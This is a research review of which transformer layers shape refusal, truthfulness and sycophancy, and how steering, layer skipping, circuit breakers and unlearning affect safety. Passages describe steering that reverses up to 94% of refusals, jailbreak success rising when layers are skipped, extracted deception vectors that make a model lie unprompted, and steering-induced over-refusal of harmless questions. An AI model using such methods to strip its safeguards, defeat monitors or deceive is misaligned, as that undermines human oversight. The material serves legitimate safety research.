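A middle layer can influence the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse, so the wording is not set only in the final layers. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 to questions about the model, Gemma still refused, but its use of words about harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate never exceeded 2.16.

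### Where refusal takes shape in a multilingual model

A model that refuses a harmful request in English often answers it in a less common language. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks and send each token through only a few.

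At layer 11, the model's harm directions were nearly the same in every language, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 among the Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. That may be a little too strong, because the English direction was about one and a half times as long as the others, and a weaker signal in the other languages could still make refusal less likely.

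At every layer, the difference between the activations of runs that ended in refusal and those of runs that ended in compliance was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. The length of this difference grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of this growth may have little to do with refusal, since activations at layer 18 are unusually large overall. But the pattern fits a model that detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in later ones.

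Intervening where the difference is largest barely worked. The direction that separated refusals from compliant answers produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts. The harm direction, added at an earlier layer while the model wrote each token, worked far better. The table shows how often it restored refusals of harmful prompts that the model had previously answered.

| Layer where the harm direction was added | Relative depth | Refusal restored |
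|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% |

The success rate for restoring refusal falls sharply after layer 10, which suggests that whether the model refuses is determined at around layers 11 and 12. These numbers are rough, since a separate test at layer 10 gave a rate of 65 percent, not 80. A random vector of equal size restored refusal in about 13 percent of cases.

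One late-layer intervention did restore refusal, by weakening a component that opposed it. Kompella and Mahajan found that the attention part of layer 18 reduced refusal, and that halving its output restored refusal in 54 percent of cases. The change made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless prompts. Attempts to strengthen the part of layer 18 that produces refusals mostly damaged the text.

A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the same general layout, with a block at layer 47 pushing towards refusal and attention at layer 40 pushing against it. Strengthening the late blocks in this model raised refusal by at most 24 percentage points, to 59 percent.

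### What happens when a single layer is missing

Adding a vector puts something new into the network, while skipping a layer shows what the model loses without that layer's computation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) used models designed to skip layers to save compute. One of them, FlexiDepth, is a version of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B that can skip any of layers 17 to 32 for a given token. On jailbreak prompts, it gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the ordinary model.

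The skipping model could still recognize harm. A probe at layer 16, before any skipping begins, detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as dangerous at layer 20 but received a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then switched single layers on or off while the model read the prompt. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 was on, but wrote it when that layer was off. Refusals rarely depended on a single layer: only six of 176, or about 3 percent, turned into harmful answers when one layer was missing. One harmful answer also turned into a refusal when a missing layer was restored.

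Single layers mattered more in a model already missing several. With FlexiDepth's usual skipping in place, restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 while the model processed the prompt cut harmful answers from 50 to 22 percent. Restoring layer 23 lowered the rate only to 47 percent, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Layers 18 and 20 lie at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63, somewhat beyond the point where harm is already readable. They may matter less in a complete model, which has more ways to compensate for a missing layer.

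The SafeDepth method trains a small network to choose which layers to run, using examples where changing the layers run made the answer safe. It lowered the rate of harmful answers on the jailbreak prompts from FlexiDepth's 42 percent to 30 percent, which is still well above the ordinary model's 8 percent.

### Why a correlation is weaker evidence

Some studies locate refusal much later. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, examined Qwen3-Next-80B, which refuses many questions about Chinese politics. For each layer, they computed a refusal direction, measured how far each prompt's activation lay along it, and correlated that measurement with a score for how strongly the model refused. The correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42 of 48, a relative depth of 0.88, and they concluded that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers.

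The correlation shows that layer 42 contains good information about whether the model will refuse, but it would do so even if layer 20 had determined the outcome and every later layer had merely passed it on. A late layer should also predict the outcome well, whatever its own role, because it comes after all the computation that might change the outcome. In Sarvam-30B, for example, refusals and compliant answers differed most at the last layer, yet pushing the model's activations along that difference hardly ever produced a refusal.

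In their best configuration, García-Ferrero and colleagues cut refusals of the political questions from 92 to 24 percent, while the model still refused 99 percent of the prompts in a standard set of harmful requests. But that configuration changed 16 layers at once, and the others reported for this model changed four or eight. None changed layer 42 alone, so the result can't be attributed to that layer. A direct test would intervene only at layer 42, then repeat an intervention of comparable strength at other layers, with random vectors as a control.

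### How written reasoning complicates steering

In a model that answers without reasoning first, an intervention on the prompt affects the answer more or less directly. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and every token feeds into the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal at one layer at a time and varied what happened to the reasoning.

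| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

When the model kept its original reasoning, steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals. That reasoning already contained reasons to refuse, and the model could attend to them at every layer, including the layers before the intervention. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, nearly all the refusals were reversed. The steered reasoning reversed 48 percent of the refusals even when it was pasted into a run without steering.

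Yang and colleagues conclude from the 70 percent figure that the original reasoning counteracts steering. But their comparison does not include a run without reasoning or steering. Removing the reasoning puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation, which might make it refuse less often even without steering. The contrast between 39 and 94 percent does not depend on this possible effect.

The best layer for steering a reasoning model may thus depend on when the steering happens. Kompella and Mahajan saw something similar in Sarvam-30B, which also reasons before it answers. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect vanished by the output. Adding it again at every generated token restored refusal in most cases. FlexiDepth, which does not write out its reasoning first, responded more to a change made while it read the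 prompt. Restoring its missing layers only during that stage cut harmful answers from 42 to 10 percent, while restoring them only as it wrote the answer cut them to 36 percent.

### Honesty and sycophancy

Work on honesty began with the narrower goal of making models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) to distinguish true answers from false ones, and the best probe reached about 83 percent accuracy. The heads with accurate probes were mostly in the early and middle layers, and only a few stood out in any layer.

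They then pushed the 48 most accurate heads in the truthful direction as the model wrote each token. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A stronger push made answers more truthful but less helpful. Because the 48 heads were spread across many layers, the effect can't be attributed to one depth. They also chose the heads by how accurately truthfulness could be read from them rather than by the effect of changing them, so other heads might have worked better.

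Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for where a model uses information about truth. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement and on a false one, then copied activations from one run into the other, one token and one layer at a time. If a copy changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false, the copied activation mattered to the answer. One important group of activations was at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, in the first half of the network's 40 layers.

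Adding a truth direction to that group made the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it did the opposite. Directions computed from a difference of means had considerably larger effects than directions from logistic regression, although both classified statements about equally well. The experiment is stronger evidence about depth than a probe's accuracy, because it located the layers by their effect on the answer. But the task was to label simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and it gave the model no incentive to deceive.

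In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) changed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the facts, among other behaviors. They took multiple-choice questions from an existing Anthropic collection, each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer, and averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers. They added or subtracted the resulting vector at a single layer, at all tokens after the user's prompt. Across the behaviors they tested, the effect peaked at about layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a layer or two later in the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 40 layers. Both peaks are about 0.4 of the way through the network, or slightly less.

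So three rather different experiments point to the first half of the network as the place to intervene. They don't show that one intervention would correct every kind of dishonesty. Ying and colleagues found that probes for true and false statements barely detected sycophantic lies, and a direction that fails to detect a behavior is a doubtful tool for correcting it.

There are fewer tests of deliberate deception. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, extracted deception vectors from a reasoning model and used them to make it deceive without being instructed to, with a success rate of 40 percent. A safety team would want to make a model tell the truth when it has some reason to lie, and this result doesn't guarantee that steering can do that.

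### Lost fluency

The clearest side effect of a late intervention is incoherent text. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction to Gemma-2-9B at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31, at strengths from half to twice the direction's natural size. Only layer 20 produced coherent text at every strength. At layer 31, adding the direction at 1.5 times its natural size made every output degenerate, probably because few layers remain after that point to dampen the change before it reaches the output scores.

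Kompella and Mahajan measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Weakening the part of layer 18 that opposes refusal raised Sarvam-30B's perplexity by 9 percent at the best setting. Doubling the output of the part that produces refusals more than doubled perplexity. Tripling the output of one shared expert in that layer raised perplexity about 24-fold and restored no refusals. They did not measure perplexity for steering at layer 10, so the evidence that earlier steering does less damage in this model is indirect.

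Steering a model too strongly can make its output incoherent even at earlier layers. In the Llama-3.1-8B replication, adding the refusal direction from layer 12 at its natural size made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless prompts in coherent sentences. With a different scaling, the model repeated the word "prohibited" until it reached the output limit.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Those 99 refusals are also a problem, because a model that refuses everything isn't useful. Even a mild intervention can make a model refuse harmless questions. When Khindkar and Povarova amplified the harmful-content features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the model refused eight of 50 ordinary questions. Asked how to learn Spanish, it refused and described learning a language as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

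Targeting a single topic limits the effect on other prompts, but only up to a point. García-Ferrero and colleagues also ran their method in reverse to make Qwen3-Next-80B refuse political questions. They raised refusals of these questions from 25 to nearly 50 percent with little effect on other prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest effect. When they tried to reach 100 percent, the model also refused most other prompts.

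A stronger push toward refusal does not always produce more refusal. Siu and colleagues used COSMIC to restore refusal in five models that had lost much of it. A push of normal size lowered the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 20 percent and caused few false refusals. At two or three times that size, one model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, gave more harmful answers than it had with no push.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its timing. When Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's missing layers only while the model processed the prompt, refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose from 12 to 28 percent. When they restored the layers for the answer as well, refusals fell to 7 percent, below the original 12 percent.

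### Changes in other safety behaviors

Intervening on one behavior can alter others that seem unrelated. Arditi and colleagues found that removing models' refusal direction lowered their TruthfulQA scores. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects on a larger scale. The researchers used five methods to steer refusal, hallucination and bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested each steered model on other safety behaviors, including sycophancy, moral judgment and political opinions.

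They scored success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

effectiveness = (score after steering − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 has an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. The measure of side effects is the root mean square of the changes on the other tests. It can hide a large drop on a single test. A drop of 30 percentage points on one of nine tests, with no change on the other eight, comes out as 10 points.

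Suppressing refusal worked better than reducing hallucination or bias, but it also lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by as much as 26 percent. Scores on social behaviors, which include sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, fell the most, by up to 76 percent. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left. These are extremes, not typical results, but they would be hard to predict from the behavior the researchers set out to change.

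The benchmark is less informative about whether a different layer would reduce the side effects. For each method, Siu and colleagues searched every second layer between 25 and 80 percent of the depth and kept the setting that best changed the target behavior. They discarded settings that noticeably altered the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, but this check did not cover the other safety behaviors. Also, one method removes a direction at all layers while others add a vector at a single layer, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of depth.

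Model size may also matter. The method that left the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests intact reduced them in two 4-billion-parameter models, from 98 to 78 percent in one and from 99 to 55 percent in the other, when García-Ferrero and colleagues used it to reduce political refusals. The researchers suspect that small models represent all kinds of refusal similarly, which would make it hard to change only one kind at any layer.

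## Which layers should be trained or frozen to keep a model safe?

Training aimed at early or middle layers can sharply reduce a model's harmful answers, and freezing a band of middle layers helps preserve its refusals when a developer trains it further. The evidence that these methods work is stronger than the evidence that they need those particular layers.

Steering works only while something is changing the model's activations during a run. Training changes the weights, so the new behavior stays with the model wherever it runs. Training also involves two choices of depth: the target layer, where the training objective measures activations, and the layers, at or before the target, whose weights are adjusted to change those activations.

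### Safety layers

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the dataset looks harmless. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that degrade safety but are hard to spot.

One option is to freeze part of the network. In 2024, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified a few consecutive layers in the middle of the network that chat models rely on to distinguish malicious queries from normal ones. To find them, the researchers first measured, at each layer, the average similarity between the activations of two normal queries and between those of a normal and a malicious query. The two averages should roughly match at layers that treat both kinds of query alike, so a gap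 between them indicates that the model has begun to treat malicious queries differently.

To find the edges of the band more precisely, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and measured how often the model refused harmless questions. If a band contributes to refusal, scaling its weights should change how often the model refuses them. This is better evidence than similarity alone because it tests how the layers affect behavior, although scaling a layer's weights also alters everything else the layer does.

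They then fine-tuned models with the safety layers frozen. This preserved significantly more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, while maintaining performance and using less compute. But freezing any layers limits how far training can move a network, so the benefit is evidence about depth only to the extent that it exceeds the benefit of freezing as many layers elsewhere. The safety layers' activations can also change even when their weights are frozen, because training can change the inputs they receive from earlier layers. Later layers can also learn to override their output.

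Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the similarity analysis on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They compared last-token activations for 500 sampled pairs of each type. In all three models, the two similarity curves almost coincided in the earliest layers, separated steeply from the middle layers on, and stayed apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content.

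That conclusion conflicts with the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose classifiers passed 95 percent accuracy within a few layers. Both results can be right because cosine similarity depends on the whole activation, while a probe can use a small part of it. Suppose normal queries have activations near (100, 0) and malicious ones near (100, 5). The cosine similarity between them is about 0.999, so a similarity curve would show almost no gap, but a probe reading only the second number could separate them perfectly. The steep rise shows where the difference becomes large, but the model may have some information about harm well before that layer.

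Differences in writing style may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues took normal queries from Alpaca and malicious ones from jailbreak prompts, so their mixed pairs differed in source as well as in harmfulness. Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on a similar contrast had mostly learned the wording of the harmful collection.

Another way to locate safety in a model is by individual neurons instead of a contiguous band of layers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched for neurons that consistently mattered when a model handled harmful queries. These made up less than 1 percent of the parameters, were mostly in the attention parts of layers and differed between languages. If that is right, freezing a whole band protects many weights that have little to do with safety and may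 leave some safety-relevant weights unfrozen.

### Circuit breakers

Freezing tries to keep the safety a model already has. Two methods from 2024 tried to add more by training the model's activations directly. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a model that could not continue a harmful answer even after an attacker had got past its refusals. Their training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. On harmful text, it minimizes

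L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

Here h_original and h_new are the activations of the original and the retrained model at a target layer, and cos is their cosine similarity. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, until the two are perpendicular. On ordinary text, it minimizes the distance between the two:

L_retain = ‖h_original − h_new‖

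At the start of training, all the weight is on the first loss. It shifts gradually until the two count equally.

In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both with 32 layers, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, or relative depths of 0.31 and 0.63. They trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the existing weights) in layers 0 to 20. In a model that also handles images, they targeted layer 16 and trained only layers 14 to 16. They chose these settings by testing them on a validation set of attacks, so the layer numbers worked in practice but are weak evidence about where a model represents harm.

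The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, averaged over ten tests (nine kinds of attack and one with no attack), and how often it refused ordinary requests from real users.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Ordinary requests refused, before | Ordinary requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

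Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percentage point on average. The training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Zou and colleagues compared Llama's activations on a harmful answer before and after training. The activations began to diverge sharply at layer 10. Those at layer 5 barely changed, although training could have altered them. Because they had applied the loss at layer 10, this result confirms that the method worked as designed but can't show that layer 10 was the right choice.

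Another approach was to leave the model unchanged and stop it whenever a probe flagged its answer. The probes used the same training data as circuit breakers and had a similar rate of false alarms. Across five tests, a linear probe, the simplest monitor, reduced harmful answers from 80.6 to 19.0 percent in Mistral and from 32.6 to 9.0 percent in Llama. Circuit breakers reduced them to 11.2 and 3.1 percent. The linear probe achieved at least 80 percent of the circuit breakers' reduction in both models, though the attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them. The probes read layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama, so good monitoring here did not require reading the layers that training had targeted.

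Zhang and colleagues later tested circuit breakers on other attacks and on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 9% | 14% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 7% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 17% | 15% | 16% |

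In Mistral, the method worked well against attacks but nearly tripled false refusals, an increase that mostly did not show up in the requests from ordinary users. In Qwen, it had almost no effect on either attacks or false refusals. Each model may need its own settings, but this comparison did not vary the layers, so it can't show whether depth was the problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false refusals to these prompts being closer to malicious prompts in activation space than ordinary prompts are. Training that moves the activations of malicious prompts tends to move theirs too. The proposed remedy keeps the same general method but gives less weight to malicious examples that resemble the wrongly refused prompts. It also puts each example refusal after the first few words of a harmful answer.

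In Llama, false refusals then fell to 25 percent, compared with 40 percent in the original model, while 9 percent of attacks succeeded. However, one of the three test sets showed no improvement, and the training data included prompts from the same family as another test set. Still, the side effects of training middle layers evidently depend a good deal on the examples and the loss.

### Unlearning

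The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is meant to make a model unable to use dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They used RMU to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but not chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

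RMU also has one loss for text the model should forget and another for text it should handle as before:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_original‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight of the retain term. The target is c·u, where u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training and c sets the target's length. Training therefore pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. If it succeeded completely, the later layers would receive nothing that distinguished one hazardous token from another.

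Li and colleagues computed the loss at a single layer, l, and changed weights only in layers l−2, l−1 and l, which saved memory and was enough in practice. They preferred earlier layers because, in their experiments, enlarging the activations there made it hard for later layers to process them.

The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Guessing scores 25 percent on all of them.

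| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

MMLU accuracy fell only slightly overall, but it fell greatly in the neighboring subjects of introductory virology and computer security. College biology and computer science held up. The ordinary text used in training came from Wikipedia, so it did little to teach the model the difference between legitimate virology and weapons research. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes this kind of training for disturbing activations without regard to the features they contain, and argues for more selective changes.

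To test whether the knowledge remained, Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to pick the right answers. The probes did only slightly better than chance, but this is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. The layers before l−2 compute exactly what they did in the original model, so unlearning can't explain why probes fail there. The weights after layer l are also unchanged, so they still hold any knowledge they held before. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

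### Comparing target layers fairly

Part of the reason RMU works better at early layers may be that its target has a fixed length, while activations are often longer at later layers. Suppose the target has length 20, and a typical activation has length 10 at an early layer and 80 at a late one. The target is then twice as long as the activation at the early layer and a quarter as long at the late one. If RMU fails at the late layer, the cause might be the target's relative length rather than the layer's depth.

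A later variant, Adaptive RMU, corrects for this. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the target becomes

β·‖h_original‖·u

where β is a constant. With β set to 2, the target is twice as long as the original activation at any layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also uses the adaptive version as one of its baselines. Any claim that early layers are better for unlearning should survive this correction.

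Circuit breakers avoid the problem on harmful text because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their own setup but could not get it to converge, and they note that a fixed target needs extensive tuning. But their method makes it hard to compare target depths fairly for a different reason. When training can change every layer up to the target, a deeper target comes with more trainable weights and might do better for that reason alone. A fair test would keep the number of trainable layers constant, as RMU does with its window of three, and move the window through the network.

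### Further training and attacks

Whether these changes last depends partly on who controls the next round of training. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can freeze any layers it chooses, but anyone who downloads the weights can unfreeze them. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* uses activations from safety-sensitive layers to find the training examples most likely to weaken refusals and remove them before training, which also requires a developer who wants the model to stay safe.

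Li and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of relearning in hosted models, since a provider can apply RMU after all other training, just before release. They acknowledge that this does not prevent relearning in open models. A change confined to three layers may be especially vulnerable, because further training would only have to reverse that change to make the knowledge in the other layers usable again.

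Determined attackers can also defeat such defenses without retraining the model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original tests of circuit breakers may have overestimated their robustness.

### What training gains and loses compared with steering

Training can have an effect that depends on the input, which is its main advantage over adding a fixed vector. Circuit breakers and RMU train the model to change its activations for a bomb recipe and preserve them for a cake recipe, although the separation is imperfect. Training also needs no extra code when the model runs, so an operator is less likely to leave the protection out by accident.

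Steering is easier to adjust than training. An engineer can change its strength between two requests, or turn it off for a user with a legitimate need. To undo training, a developer needs the original weights, or must have kept the changes in removable adapters. Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists, which means maintaining two models and verifying who may use the original.

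It is also harder to see what training has changed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists this as a limitation of RMU, along with the compute its updates require, and proposes holding selected sparse autoencoder features at fixed values instead. Engineers can at least inspect those features when the model refuses a harmless question.

A mistaken intervention may look quite different to an ordinary user from a normal refusal. Circuit breakers can make the model's text incoherent, and RMU can make the model produce gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has activated, so that the system can stop the answer and display the reason to the user.

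## Is the best layer for detection also the best layer for intervention?

The best layer for detection is often not the best layer for intervention. The distance between the two varies widely, and either can be the earlier one. Five studies from 2026 looked for both layers in the same models. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. Bajwa and Poesio studied three safety-relevant behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B, and Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) in three chat models. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) used models that transcribe speech.

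The table lists the layers that worked best for detection and for intervention, with relative depths in brackets. A range means that the researchers steered several neighboring layers together.

| Model | Property | Best detection layer | Best steering layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Emotion | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Emotion | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |
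| Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 12 (0.38) | 11–15 (0.34–0.47) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High-stakes awareness | 20 (0.63) | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 19 (0.59) | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 14 (0.44) | 10 (0.31) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Truthfulness | 16 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Truthfulness | 24 (0.50) | 21 (0.44) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment | 14 (0.44) | 28 (0.88) |
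| Qwen3.5-9B | Sentiment | 18 (0.56) | 28 (0.88) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Sentiment | 21 (0.44) | 24 (0.50) |
| MDLM (diffusion) | Sentiment | 8 (0.67) | 5–7 (0.42–0.58) |
| SEDD (diffusion) | Sentiment | 11 (0.92) | 8–10 (0.67–0.83) |
| Whisper (speech) | Speaker's sex | 9 (0.38) | 23 (0.96) |
| HuBERT (speech) | Speaker's age | 13 (0.54) | 12 (0.50) |

(For the three emotion models, these are the published relative depths, which run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.)

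Only deception, high-stakes awareness, sycophancy and truthfulness are close to what a safety team would want to monitor. The detection column is also less exact than it looks, because detection scores plateau.

### Emotion in multimodal models

Wang and colleagues collected 375 texts, recordings and images that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. At every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, they trained linear probes to classify the emotion in the recordings and images, then tested the probes on the texts. The probes classified about 56 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The best detection layer is the one where this transfer was most accurate, so a probe trained and tested only on text might have been most accurate at a different layer.

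The steering vector at each layer was the difference between the mean activations for samples of one emotion and for neutral samples, with the two directions along which activations varied most removed. It was added at 12 percent of the activation's length, so its relative size was the same at every layer. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the model's text expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the change in that probability.

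In a 30-prompt experiment on joy in Qwen2.5-Omni, steering in the right zone was up to 26 times as strong as steering at the best detection layer.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone (best for detection) | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

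The factor of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, which compares four layers with one. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 gives a factor of about 7 (0.152 divided by 0.021), and the intervals for both effects include zero. This ratio is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, layer 18 would be only 1.2 times as strong. The difference between the two layers, 0.131, is easier to interpret. If the two results are treated as independent, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.32, so this experiment alone can't rule out chance.

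Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the position of the layers rather than their number, but adding layers produced the larger absolute gain. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13, and going from layer 18 to all four layers adds another 0.40. In their tests on pairs of layers, 8 of 12 pairs raised joy by more than the sum of the two layers' separate effects.

*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a similar dependence on the number of layers. Steering at one layer, chosen because probes worked about as well there as anywhere, did not change the model's behavior. The steering produced a shift at that layer, but the shift vanished a few layers later. Steering a range of layers carried the shift through to the output. A null result at a single layer may therefore mean that steering needed more layers rather than a different location. A fair comparison for Qwen2.5-Omni would have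 tested four middle layers against four late ones.

A sweep over all 28 layers gives better evidence that position matters. Wang and colleagues steered one layer at a time for three emotions and generated 16,800 texts. Effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three, and peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). So layer 27 does seem to be a poor place to steer emotion, which is unsurprising for the last layer. The exact peak is less certain, because for the three emotions combined it was layer 18 with weaker steering and layer 20 with stronger steering.

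Before the experiments, the study set two criteria, either of which would count as a separation between the best layers for detection and steering. The correlation between detection accuracy and steering effect across layers had to be below 0.30, or their peaks had to be at least five layers apart. The peaks were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in the three models, which met the distance criterion. The correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36, so no model met the correlation criterion. Layers that detected emotion well also tended to steer it somewhat better, even though the best layers differed. The distance between peaks is also the less reliable measure, because a flat curve has no clear peak.

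The paper calls the steering zone an "architectural invariant" because all three steering peaks fell between 0.48 and 0.74, while the detection peaks ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Three models are weak evidence for that claim, since three depths picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six.

One of the three peaks is also doubtful. When Wang and colleagues steered four layers of MiniCPM-o-4.5 towards joy, the effect was 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. We can't learn much about where steering works best from a model that barely responds to it. MiniCPM-o-4.5 is also the only one of the three models in which the detection peak came before the steering peak.

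Emotion is not a safety behavior, and most of the effect was on joy. When GPT-5.5 rated a larger set of 150 texts, its joy ratings rose by 0.246, but its sadness and anger ratings rose by only about 0.02 each. Wang and colleagues mention a preliminary test in which middle-to-late layers also beat the best detection layer at steering a safety behavior, but they give no figures and treat the result only as a hint.

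### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio come closest to addressing the question a safety team would ask, because they tested three relevant behaviors in one model with one procedure. For detection, they chose the earliest layer at which a difference-of-means probe reached its highest AUROC in cross-validation. For steering, they measured how much a change at each layer matters using the normalized indirect effect (NIE), which they adapted from Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements.

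To compute it for deception, they show the model a short dialogue and ask whether the assistant in it was deceptive. The model does not write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities of the two possible answers and subtract one from the other:

PD = P(YES) − P(NO)

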